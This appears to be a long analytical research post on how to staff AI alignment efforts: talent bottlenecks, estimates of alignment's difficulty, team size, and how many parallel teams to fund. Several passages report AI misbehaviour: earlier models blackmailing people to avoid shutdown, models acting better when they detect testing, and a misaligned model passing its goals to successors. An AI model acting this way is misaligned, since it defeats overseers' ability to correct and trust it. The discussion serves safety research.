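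These sources are less independent than they look. Kidd wrote the memo, guided Teichman's study and helped inspire the list from 80,000 Hours. Much of the published evidence on hiring in AI safety comes from him or from MATS, so if they are wrong about the bottleneck, other writers are likely to repeat the mistake. Kairos and Constellation, which are partly independent sources, confirm that people who can build and run organisations are scarce, but not that research leads are the scarcest.

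### Whether able people are going unused

A few months after Kidd's memo, *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) argued that the field already had far more capable people than it could employ. Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research, and thought its applicants could staff a handful of new organisations. He estimated that there were twice as many people who could contribute within a month of starting as there were places, and 20 times as many who could do so within half a year, given decent mentorship. He had no solid method for either estimate and relied on what he had seen of rejected applicants.

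Hobbhahn wanted new organisations because the existing ones were growing too slowly. He compared alignment with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. He reasoned that if alignment is about as hard, the field has to grow roughly a thousandfold. He thought a handful of existing organisations could grow tenfold every four years, but given his expectations for AI progress, the field needed to grow tenfold every two. The comparison is loose because much of the labour in both projects went into building things, which alignment may not require. His weaker point holds without the comparison. If a new organisation fails, its staff can join another one, and many of them would otherwise have done no safety work.

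Hobbhahn accepted that mentors and research leads were scarce, but did not think the field had to wait for them. He thought many people he knew could run an agenda for three to ten others despite having no experience of leading research, and that they would make mistakes and improve. Kidd thinks people learn to lead mainly from mentors, while Hobbhahn thinks many can learn by leading. If Hobbhahn is right, part of the shortage comes from organisations and funders refusing to let inexperienced people lead.

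Hobbhahn also answered the argument that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the results and already have jobs. He said nobody can reliably tell in advance who the exceptional researchers will be. The weak link between MATS applications and later performance supports his claim.

Several people objected to his proposal. One reader thought that most people who could found an organisation would achieve more as senior managers in an existing one. A large organisation that grows by 10% also adds more people than a small one growing at the same rate. Hobbhahn himself advised almost everyone to stay where they were, except those whose agendas could occupy many more people than their employers would give them. Another reader had preferred expanding existing groups but changed their mind after talking to staff there. Larger organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction,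 and one project's reputation can affect the others.

A third reader asked why some organisations were advertising such high salaries if there were so many suitable candidates. We would expect high pay if people who can work unsupervised are scarce, even if many others are not hired. The high salaries therefore count against the upper end of Hobbhahn's range, which depends on people who still need mentoring.

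In 2023, a shortage of grantmakers was limiting the number of new teams, alongside any shortage of researchers. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person working mainly on technical research grants at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. She said there were new organisations she would be excited to fund, but she lacked the time to evaluate every plausible proposal. She also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to train or study, because seed funding for less experienced founders often led to complications.

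Money has since become easier to get, at least for training. Coefficient Giving has granted Kairos $50 million over two years. But only about 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, according to one of them, and they still leave promising proposals unfunded for lack of time.

New organisations may also add less variety than their number suggests. Hobbhahn recommended that founders without a plan spend their first year or so copying or extending other people's work. Some of them may develop original agendas later, but until then their groups would not count as independent teams. The people Hobbhahn describes could probably fill many more jobs, but his evidence doesn't show how many of them could supply a new approach.

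### The case for more founders

Kidd has since put more weight on founders. 80,000 Hours included them in the list it made after speaking to him, and he argues that the field undervalues them. Researchers in AI safety tend to get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than people who start organisations, which gives able people who could do either good reason to choose research. Kidd also thinks that the cautious, sceptical people who worry most about AI often don't like starting companies. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, which discourages other people from starting one.

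Kidd's figures for MATS show applications from would-be fellows growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from would-be mentors growing 2.2-fold. Over the same period, the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. He concludes that the field needs more founders and training programmes to put this talent to use. The faster growth in mentor applications is also some evidence against a shortage of mentors, but not all applicants will be good at mentoring, and supervising a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than employing one.

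The evidence that founders are scarce is mostly anecdotal. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many AI safety organisations start each year, how many survive and how many do useful work. The incubators that support new founders do not appear to have reported a lack of promising candidates. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Kidd also has a personal stake in the question as the head of MATS, which trains people and has added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 fellowship (MATS, 2026).

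Hobbhahn suspected that few people could both found an organisation and lead its research well, but one person can choose the research while another raises money and hires. More founders would therefore help most if there are research leads who have good plans but don't want to run an organisation, and much less if good plans are scarce. Kairos intends to open an incubator in early 2027, but it is mainly for projects outside technical research, so it may add few alignment teams.

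### How long it takes to train more leads

A calculation with invented inputs illustrates how slowly mentorship could add leads. Suppose a field has 30 research leads, each can train two people at a time, and training takes three years. Suppose also that every trainee who stays becomes a lead and immediately starts training others.

After three years, the original 30 leads have trained 60 more, making 90. Those leads then train 180, so after six years there are 270. If half of the trainees leave as soon as they finish, the first round adds only 30 leads and the second adds 60, for a total of 120. The total is even lower if established leads also leave, or if most of them don't train anyone.

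| Assumption | Leads after three years | Leads after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Every lead trains two people and nobody leaves | 90 | 270 |
| Half of the trainees leave when they finish | 60 | 120 |
| Half of everyone leaves after each round, including established leads | 45 | About 68 |
| One lead in three trains people, and nobody leaves | 50 | About 83 |
| One lead in three trains people, and half of the trainees leave | 40 | About 53 |

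The lower rows are probably more realistic. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, and its autumn fellowship lasts ten weeks. Two trainees per lead for three years is a much heavier load. As Hobbhahn pointed out, leads at frontier labs also have little reason to take it on, because they already have good colleagues, high pay and plenty of computing power.

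Three years may be an overestimate for some people. Kairos used to estimate that the most promising participants in its programmes took one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, which leads people to leave university or well-paid jobs sooner to work on AI safety. The new estimate is a better guide to how fast the field can gain contributors than to how fast it can gain people able to lead research.

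The result is very sensitive to the length of training. If training took 18 months, the first row would reach 2,430 leads after six years. No field is likely to grow that fast, because it would run out of suitable trainees, money or good ideas first. With three years of training, no row gains a lead before the end of the third year. A funder who expects the decisive work to happen sooner would have to look for leads among people already well into their training, or among contributors nobody has yet asked to lead.

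## Estimating what one credible attempt needs

Research leads take years to train, so the number of possible teams depends heavily on how many leads each attempt would use. That depends on how hard alignment is and what kind of problem it is. The whole field may be too small for one attempt if alignment resembles a large engineering programme, but five of the right people might be enough if it requires an idea that only a few people could have. Researchers disagree about which is true, so anyone who gives a staffing figure has to assume one or the other.

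### Comparing alignment with earlier projects

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a well-known diagram that places how hard alignment might be on a scale labeled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP and impossible. Roger's LessWrong essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates how many person-years the projects named on the scale took, then compares how finished alignment looks with how finished those projects looked after the same amount of work.

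| Project | Person-years | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | 1700–1900 | Safety inventions, thermodynamics, materials testing, safety codes and boiler inspection |
| Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903–1972 | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, not only its safety |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 so far | 1971–2026 | Mathematicians' work on a problem they have not solved |
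| AI safety | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | 2001–2026 | Safety and alignment research, plus theory of how language models learn |

P versus NP is the question of whether computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

AI models produced most of these figures. Roger asked Anthropic's Claude for Fermi estimates, rough calculations that combine a guess about each part. For AI safety he asked both Claude and ChatGPT, several times each. Claude's ranges all fell between 3,800 and 12,600 person-years, while ChatGPT's two most thorough attempts gave 9,000 to 23,000 and 12,000 to 26,000. Most of the gap came from how much each model increased McAleese's headcounts to account for people he had missed. Roger could not find a reason for the difference, and half-seriously wondered whether one of the models was deliberately giving him a bad answer. His range runs from the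 lowest to the highest figure across all the estimates, with about 10,000 as the middle.

To check that range, suppose a field has *N* people and has grown steadily by a fraction *r* each year. Its work so far then comes to about *N* / ln(1 + *r*) person-years. McAleese's 620 technical researchers and 21% growth give about 3,300. Adding his 500 non-technical staff, if their number grew equally fast, gives about 5,900. The 400 to 700 FTEs who work on alignment give 2,100 to 3,700 at the same rate. So the bottom of Roger's range is about right for technical safety research, but the top is more than four times the total for McAleese's two lists together. McAleese missed some people, but probably too few to explain that gap.

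The steam-engine figure has a different problem. Claude attributed 10,000 to 20,000 person-years to boiler inspectors, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, but that would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The lower range might be right if there were few inspectors in the early decades, but the essay does not say so. Even on the lower range, inspectors did at least two-thirds of the work. They applied what engineers already knew, which is closer to checking finished AI products than to alignment research. Excluding them, steam-engine safety took between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, and AI safety has probably had about that much already.

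This correction strengthens one of Roger's conclusions. He thinks alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety, because the engineers were further ahead after a similar amount of work. By about 1870, after roughly 3,600 person-years, they had good safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics. By 27,000 person-years they were almost finished, which very few alignment researchers would say of their own field. If only research should count, the engineers made this progress with even less work.

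His other conclusion, that alignment is probably easier than Apollo, has weaker support. About 97% of the Apollo total is NASA's work from 1958 onwards, much of which went into building and flying hardware. Roger could not separate safety from the rest of rocketry, so he is comparing a safety field with a whole industry. He notes that rocketry had used 3,600 to 27,000 person-years by some point between 1945 and 1954, when most informed people thought a Moon landing was at least decades away. Alignment feels further along to him, partly because investors are betting that companies can build and control AI as capable as people. But companies could succeed in building such AI and still fail to control it.

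Both comparisons depend on how much of alignment is finished. Roger guesses about 10%, or perhaps 20% leaving out detailed, routine work like the inspectors'. To reach that estimate, he went through a list of reasons AI might be lethal, published in 2022 by the field's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and asked what had changed. Some of the problems have shrunk. Researchers once worried that nobody could write down human values precisely enough for a machine, but language models pick up a good understanding of those values from text, though Roger points out that an AI could understand them perfectly and still not care. He also credits advances such as work on model organisms that lie and sabotage code.

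The survey is a good argument that the field has made progress, but it does not explain why the estimate is 10% rather than 3% or 30%. Roger says the number comes from his gut. He is more confident that the field is not 40% done.

Taken literally, the guess implies that solving alignment would take between 18,000 person-years (3,600 divided by 20%) and 270,000 (27,000 divided by 10%). Today's 400 to 700 alignment researchers would supply only 2,000 to 3,500 person-years over the next five years, which by this estimate is too few to complete even one solution.

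But a credible attempt only has to find out whether its approach works, which can take far less work. In Claude's estimate, the scientists who developed thermodynamics needed 500 to 1,200 person-years, a small part of what it took to make boilers safe. Whether an approach to alignment can be tested with as little work depends on what kind of problem alignment is.

### Engineering, a missing idea, or repeated correction

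Roger expects alignment to be mostly engineering. He argues that people in most fields make things safe by adding one precaution after another, studying failures and patching holes until the risk is low enough. He expects AI safety to resemble air or nuclear safety. Different people can work on different precautions, so more staff means faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, seems to agree that more effort would reduce the risk. Transformer quotes him as writing that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

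If they are right, an attempt should be large, and the field might do best to make only one. Apollo's managers could divide the work because they knew what each part had to do and could test whether it did. Alignment researchers can do the same for faults in current models, but they have no agreed test yet for whether a system much more capable than its testers is aligned, so that part of the work is harder to divide among hundreds of people.

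Other researchers think the field is missing an idea. Roger says this view requires two beliefs: that most current work will not carry over to superintelligence, and that success depends on some abstract advance that very few people are working on or able to make. P versus NP is a comparable problem. In 55 years mathematicians have shown that three kinds of proof cannot settle it, and nobody thinks hiring a thousand engineers would help. An attempt of this kind needs only a few people, but they must be capable of making the advance, and no one can say how long it will take them.

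Roger doubts that alignment is like this. He says cryptography may depend on a single hard discovery, but most safety work does not. He also questions the assumption that people could only motivate a superintelligence with methods too clever for it to understand. He knows how hormones such as oxytocin make him care about his family, and he is happy to keep caring. Perhaps a much more intelligent mind could also understand its own motives and keep them.

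The example is weaker than Roger suggests, because it also shows a designer failing. He admits that evolution gave him drives that usually led his ancestors to have children, but that he does not care much about maximising his number of descendants. If he did, he would have become a sperm donor. An AI content with almost the right motives could still be a disaster. Roger replies that people can design more carefully than evolution did, which is reasonable but is not evidence that they have.

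Both views may be partly right. Steam-engine safety was mostly routine work, but engineers could not have done it well without thermodynamics, and Roger accepts that alignment may need a new theory of the same kind. If it does, a small group should come first and a large one later.

Third, developers might solve alignment by correcting one model after another. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike gives evidence for this from 2025. Anthropic tests its models with automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges what it did. By this measure, the model Anthropic released in September was much better aligned than the two it released in May, and its November model was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over roughly the same period.

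Leike was most impressed by how simple the remedies were. For example, earlier models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown, and Anthropic nearly eliminated this kind of behaviour by adding some training data aimed at it. Earlier that year Leike had been worried enough to write an internal memo about where things were heading, but he now says it aged badly. He also calls the auditing measure very imperfect. One weakness is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. He thinks this made only a small difference to Anthropic's results, but says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

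Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that AI systems already try to do roughly what people want, though he is not fully convinced. He also argues that researchers can fail many times and learn, provided no single model gets far enough ahead of the rest of the world to take control of it. He thinks none will, because training a new model is expensive and its abilities improve slowly during training. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic, cutting his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

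Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but he thinks this is weak evidence about the hard part of alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says alignment would be no harder than making steam engines safe if researchers only had to train away faults they could easily see, but he thinks it could be as hard as the Apollo program, and perhaps nearly as hard as P versus NP.

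His argument is about which dangers the field has actually met. In early 2024 he gave rough odds that each of three processes would lead to catastrophe:

- The initial training on text could produce a misaligned model by itself. He put this at 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5% because it has not happened.
- Reinforcement learning (training by reward) could bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. He put this at 10–15%. Researchers have met it, but so far only in forms that are easy to spot.
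- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, could reward a model for gathering resources and power. He put this at 20–25%. In November 2025 he still thought it the most worrying of the three, and said developers had barely begun to train models in this way.

So the good results of 2025 apply mostly to the least likely of the three and to the easy version of the second. Hubinger also disputes that there will be many chances. If developers use a misaligned model to help design the next one, it could pass on its own goals without having to seize power itself, and every later round of correction would start from a corrupted model.

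Hubinger's objection seems right about the limits of the evidence. Leike accepts most of it, since he also says that alignment is unsolved for systems whose actions people can't follow. But repeated correction is the only one of the three approaches with a record of measured success on real models, and a team would be foolish to ignore it. A team that relies on it needs access to each new generation of models and must explain what it will do when people can no longer check the results.

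### Why more staff may not save time

Roger also estimates how long the job might take. If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, in five years it will have done about two and a half times as much work as it has so far, so a job that is 10% finished now would be 25% finished. If growth rose to 50% a year, the field would have done four times as much work, and the job would be 40% finished. His arithmetic is right, but he assumes that every person-year adds equal progress, regardless of who does the work and in what order.

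Some work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project takes 100 person-years, and 20 of those go to steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. If *n* people can divide the other 80 perfectly, the project takes 20 + 80/*n* years. One person needs 100 years, eight people need 30, and eighty people need 21. No number of people can finish in less than 20. For a team with a five-year deadline, the length of that sequence matters more than the number of staff.

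One such limit in repeated correction is how often new models are released. Anthropic's three sets of releases in 2025 came about four months and then two months apart. At intervals of two to four months, a team would see 12 to 24 generations in four years. Hiring more people would let the team run more tests on each generation, but it would not make the next one arrive sooner.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He gave three reasons. Newcomers take time to learn the work, and experienced staff have to stop to teach them. Some tasks cannot be divided. And the number of pairs of people who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 190 among twenty and 3,160 among eighty.

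Brooks himself called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It applies to projects that are already late, and managers can often avoid the problem by hiring early or splitting the work into parts that need little coordination. Later studies of software projects have given mixed results. For *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues assembled what they believed was the largest curated collection of projects from the code-sharing site GitHub for studying how team size affects productivity. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which replicates their work, they found that the average person produced less in a larger team on every productivity measure they used. But *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than team size, though this advantage began to fade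 beyond ten members.

Lower output per person is also a weaker finding than Brooks's law. If each member of a team of eight produces 100 units of work and each member of a team of sixteen produces 80, the larger team still does 60% more. This research is a reason not to double an experimental alignment team shortly before a deadline, but it gives no reason to keep such a team small from the beginning. It has little bearing on theoretical work, where the hard part is having the idea.

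### Whether small teams have better ideas

People who favour many small alignment groups can cite a study of scientific teams by Wu, Wang and Evans. The 2017 version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to see whether each one replaced the ideas it built on or developed them further. The version published in *Nature* in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

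They measured this by what later papers cite. A paper's disruption score is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*), where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4.

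Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single-author papers were as likely as five-author papers to be among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Some of this could be because different people work on different problems. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject.

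The central result may come from the formula. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) points out that larger teams cite more references. A longer list raises *R*, and it also raises *B* by making later papers more likely to cite one of those references alongside the new paper. Both effects push the score down or towards zero, however original the paper is. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, the pattern reversed and larger teams scored as more disruptive.

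They also built a new measure, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. To test both measures, they checked how often each ranked a paper that experts had honoured, such as a Nobel-winning one, above an ordinary paper. Across six sets of honoured papers, the new measure did so 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the old one and 50% for guessing. On the new measure, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

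This is a serious problem for the original finding, at least for scientific papers; Huang and Xie did not study patents or software. They also cite an earlier study in which the link between small teams and disruption largely disappeared after accounting for references and citations. Their result doesn't prove that adding people makes research more original, and they don't claim that it does, since large teams may get better equipment or choose different topics.

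Even if everyone accepted their results, neither study would settle how to staff an alignment team. Both treat a paper's authors as a team, and an organisation of eighty people can publish papers written by three of them. The sociologist John Walsh told The Conversation that the effects Wu and colleagues found appear even between one and ten authors, which is about the size of a project within a larger organisation. Wu and colleagues also took their data on papers only from journals, and the exceptions to their pattern included computing, where researchers usually publish at conferences. Small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, which matters because most small alignment groups depend on grants.

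Papers by one or two authors took much longer to attract attention than papers by ten. If this result holds, it is worrying for small groups, because an alignment idea that other researchers ignore for a decade may come too late to use. Team size appears to be a poor guide to originality, so each attempt should be as large as its work requires.

### A checklist for one attempt

Two examples cover most of the plausible range: a small theory group looking for a missing idea, and a large empirical group that tests and corrects successive models and prepares for when people can no longer check the results. If alignment is a problem on the scale of Apollo, neither these groups nor any other team drawn from today's field could attempt it.

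| What the attempt needs | Small theory group | Large empirical group |
|---|---|---|
| Research leads | 1 or 2 (assumption) | 3 to 6 (assumption) |
| Research contributors | 3 to 8, mostly mathematicians and computer scientists (assumption) | 35 to 75, mostly engineers and experimenters, including managers (assumption) |
| Compute | Enough to train small models (assumption) | Enough to retrain large models many times (assumption; no reliable cost) |
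| Model access | Publicly available models (assumption) | The internals and training of several generations of models near the frontier (inferred from the work that Leike and Hubinger describe) |
| Years | 5 to 10 (assumption) | 4 (OpenAI's target in 2023) |
| Outside critics | 2 or 3 theorists who do not share the group's starting point (assumption) | A separate team with the same model access, whose job is to find failures (assumption) |
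| Total work, without critics | 20 to 100 person-years | About 150 to 320 person-years |

The theory group needs few leads because it is testing one idea, and a second lead mainly protects it against losing the first. The empirical group needs more because it has to cover Hubinger's nine lines of research, which include interpretability, model organisms and methods for overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Three to six leads could cover them if each took one to three lines. The field is shorter of leads than of any other people, so a wrong guess in this row would change the number of possible teams the most.

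The only published timetable in the table comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team. AXRP's *24* (2023) describes the team's four-year plan to build the kind of AI alignment researcher that Leike still aims for and have it solve the rest of the problem. The team was gone long before the four years were up, so nobody knows whether the plan was realistic. The table assumes two to four times the team's 20 or so people, which is close to the target of 40 to 80 staff at another organisation, Resolution.

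The estimate of 5 to 10 years for the theory group is even less certain, and such work can take far longer than expected, as P versus NP has. Roger thinks the field should aim to finish in about five years. A theory group that started today might therefore have only about five years, the low end of the estimate, and hiring more people would probably not speed up the work.

Both groups also need good AI tools. Around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. By that measure, a group without such tools would need 11% to 33% more people to do the same work. The tools have improved since, so the number of extra people needed is probably larger now.

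The outside critics are easy to leave out of a budget, but a theory group needs them because it can work for years from a false assumption without any experiment to expose it. An empirical group needs them because it chooses the tests by which it judges its own success. Its critics have to run their own tests, so they need the same access to models as the group, which only the frontier labs can grant. Even an independent organisation with money, leads and engineers could not make the large attempt unless a frontier lab agreed to provide access.

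## Deciding how many parallel attempts are worth having

The number of parallel attempts worth running depends largely on how many people each one needs. With 120 people, about ten attempts could make sense if ten people are enough for each, but if each needs sixty, two attempts may be better than three with forty people each. Whatever their size, teams that share a false assumption will fail together, and every extra team is one more that might wrongly announce success.

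### What each extra team adds

Suppose every team has the same chance *p* of success, and one team's result does not affect the others' chances. One team fails with probability 1 − *p*, two teams both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *N* teams all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Nobody knows the value of *p* for an alignment team. If it were 10%, five teams would have a 41% chance of at least one success, and ten would have 65%. Each extra team adds less because it matters only if all the others fail. The second team adds 9 percentage points and the tenth adds about 4.

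If *p* were 1%, ten teams would have a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and the tenth would add almost as much as the first. People who are pessimistic about each approach therefore have more reason to want many of them, as long as the field can support them. Kidd's case for parallel research rests on this arithmetic.

Economists have studied the same choice in weapons development. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models how many competing projects the US Air Force should run early in a programme. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and any other design takes $100 million and 50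 months. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, and chooses a good design if it has one.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
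| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Two prototypes cost less overall than one. The second adds $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. If we also count the cost of delay, three prototypes are best.

Scherer objects that Nelson didn't consider trying designs one after another. If the Air Force built up to three prototypes in turn and stopped at the first good one, it would spend only $80.4 million on average but would need 65.7 months. If each month costs $1 million, that is still worse than building three at once. Alignment researchers who expect to have little time should give delay a lot of weight, which favours running attempts in parallel. But in Scherer's own calculations, spreading the trials over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, while third and fourth rounds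 added little.

It can be hard to tell early which attempt will succeed. In 1942 the US authorities were supporting five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, and Scherer notes that the ranking of how promising the methods seemed changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities cancelled its production plant within a year.

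Nelson thought parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Alignment research also needs a large advance, nobody knows which approach will produce it, and a small theory group is cheap. But every path in Nelson's example ends with a working aircraft, and test flights show which designs are good. An alignment attempt may produce nothing, and researchers have no equivalent of a test flight for a superintelligent system. Nelson's Air Force can also buy another prototype without taking engineers away from the last one, whereas alignment teams compete for the same few research leaders.

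### Teams that fail for the same reason

Multiplying the teams' chances of failure is valid only if no single cause can make them all fail. Suppose instead that every team relies on the same assumption, such as that people can reliably judge a model's work, and that there is a 50% chance it is false. If it is false, every team fails. If it is true, each team independently has a 20% chance of success. A single team still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of *N* teams succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^*N*).

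| Teams | Chance of at least one success, independent teams | Chance of at least one success, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Adding teams can never raise the last column above 50%. The shared assumption hardly matters with two teams, so a field could easily overlook it until it had funded many more teams.

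A funder with five such teams should look for a different kind of team before paying for a sixth of the same kind. The sixth would raise the chance of success from 34% to 37%. A team that also had a 10% chance but did not depend on the shared assumption would raise it to 40%. Even with a 5% chance, the different team would add as much as the sixth similar one.

Software engineers have tested whether teams that work separately fail independently, because N-version programming is based on that assumption. In this method, several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method dates from 1978 and was used mostly in safety-critical systems, since *N* versions cost roughly *N* times as much as one.

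*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

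The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the limited precision their programs used. More than one forgot that there are two ways for three points to lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Perhaps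 some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, so people make mistakes in the same places even without any contact.

This is a warning for alignment, where separate teams will also face the same hard parts. But the experiment covered only one task, no program was longer than 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that extra versions might add less reliability than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

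The tenfold excess of joint failures cannot carry over to alignment, because alignment teams probably fail most of the time. If two independent teams each fail 90% of the time, both will fail 81% of the time. A shared weakness can raise this to at most 90%, but that increase would cut the chance of at least one success from 19% to 10%, removing the whole benefit of the second team.

Nobody is likely to measure how strongly alignment teams' failures are correlated. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. Independence will be harder to establish for alignment teams, because each attempt will happen once, whereas engineers can run a program a million times. Funders will have to judge independence from the teams' assumptions,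 as Dung and Mai did when they compared techniques by the conditions that could make them fail.

### Dividing a fixed staff

So far, each new team has added people to the total. If the total is fixed, a new team makes the others smaller. Suppose 120 people divide equally into teams, and a team of *n* people has a chance of success *p*(*n*) = 0.3*n*² / (*n*² + 900).

This formula is invented for illustration. Under it, a very small team has little chance of success, adding people soon raises that chance a great deal, and it then levels off just below 30%. A team of 30 has a 15% chance, half the maximum. One team of 120 has a 28% chance. Splitting them into two teams of 60 gives each team a 24% chance, and a 42% chance that at least one succeeds. That combined chance is 47% with three equal teams, 48% with four and 46% with five.

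The best number of teams depends on how large each team needs to be. The table also shows what happens if a team reaches half its maximum chance with 10 people or with 60 (replacing the 900 in the formula with 100 or 3,600).

| Teams | People in each | Half the maximum chance at 10 people | At 30 people | At 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 30% | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 60 | 50% | 42% | 28% |
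| 3 | 40 | 63% | 47% | 25% |
| 4 | 30 | 72% | 48% | 22% |
| 5 | 24 | 77% | 46% | 19% |
| 10 | 12 | 86% | 34% | 11% |

For curves of this shape, the best team size is close to the size at which a team reaches half its maximum chance of success. Small errors in the number of teams barely reduce the overall chance of success. In the middle case, for example, three teams do almost as well as four. Large errors reduce it much more. A funder who set up ten teams, believing that ten people were enough when the real figure was 60, would have an 11% chance of success instead of 28%.

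The shape of the curve matters even more than the size of the teams. If both *n*² terms became *n* and the 900 became 30, the first person on a team would add the most and each later person less. The best arrangement would then be 120 people working alone, with a 69% chance that at least one succeeds. But all 120 would have to be able to lead an attempt, and clearly not everyone in the alignment field can. The need for a lead is also a reason to expect that very small teams will often achieve little.

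A cause of failure that all the teams share would lower every figure in the table by the same proportion, so it would not change the best way to divide the staff. But it would make extra teams less worthwhile compared with other uses of the money.

These examples treat every approach as equally promising. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asks what scientists should do when one method is better than another. He imagines *N* chemists trying to find a molecule's structure by one of two methods. If *n* of them use a method, its chance of success is *p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p*ᵢ is the chance it would have with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods cannot both work. The best number of chemists to put on the stronger method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / (2*k*).

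Suppose there are 120 chemists, *k* is 0.03, and the methods have maximum chances of 50% and 20%. About 75 chemists should use the stronger method and 45 the weaker one. This gives them a 60% chance of success, compared with 49% if everyone used the stronger method. But with 30 chemists or fewer, nobody should work on the weaker method. Kitcher reaches a similar result for methods that need a critical mass of people. The chemists should divide if there are enough of them to staff both methods fully. If they can fully staff only one, dividing can still be best, provided the weaker method is not much less promising. Everyone should join the stronger method only if the group is no larger than one method can use.

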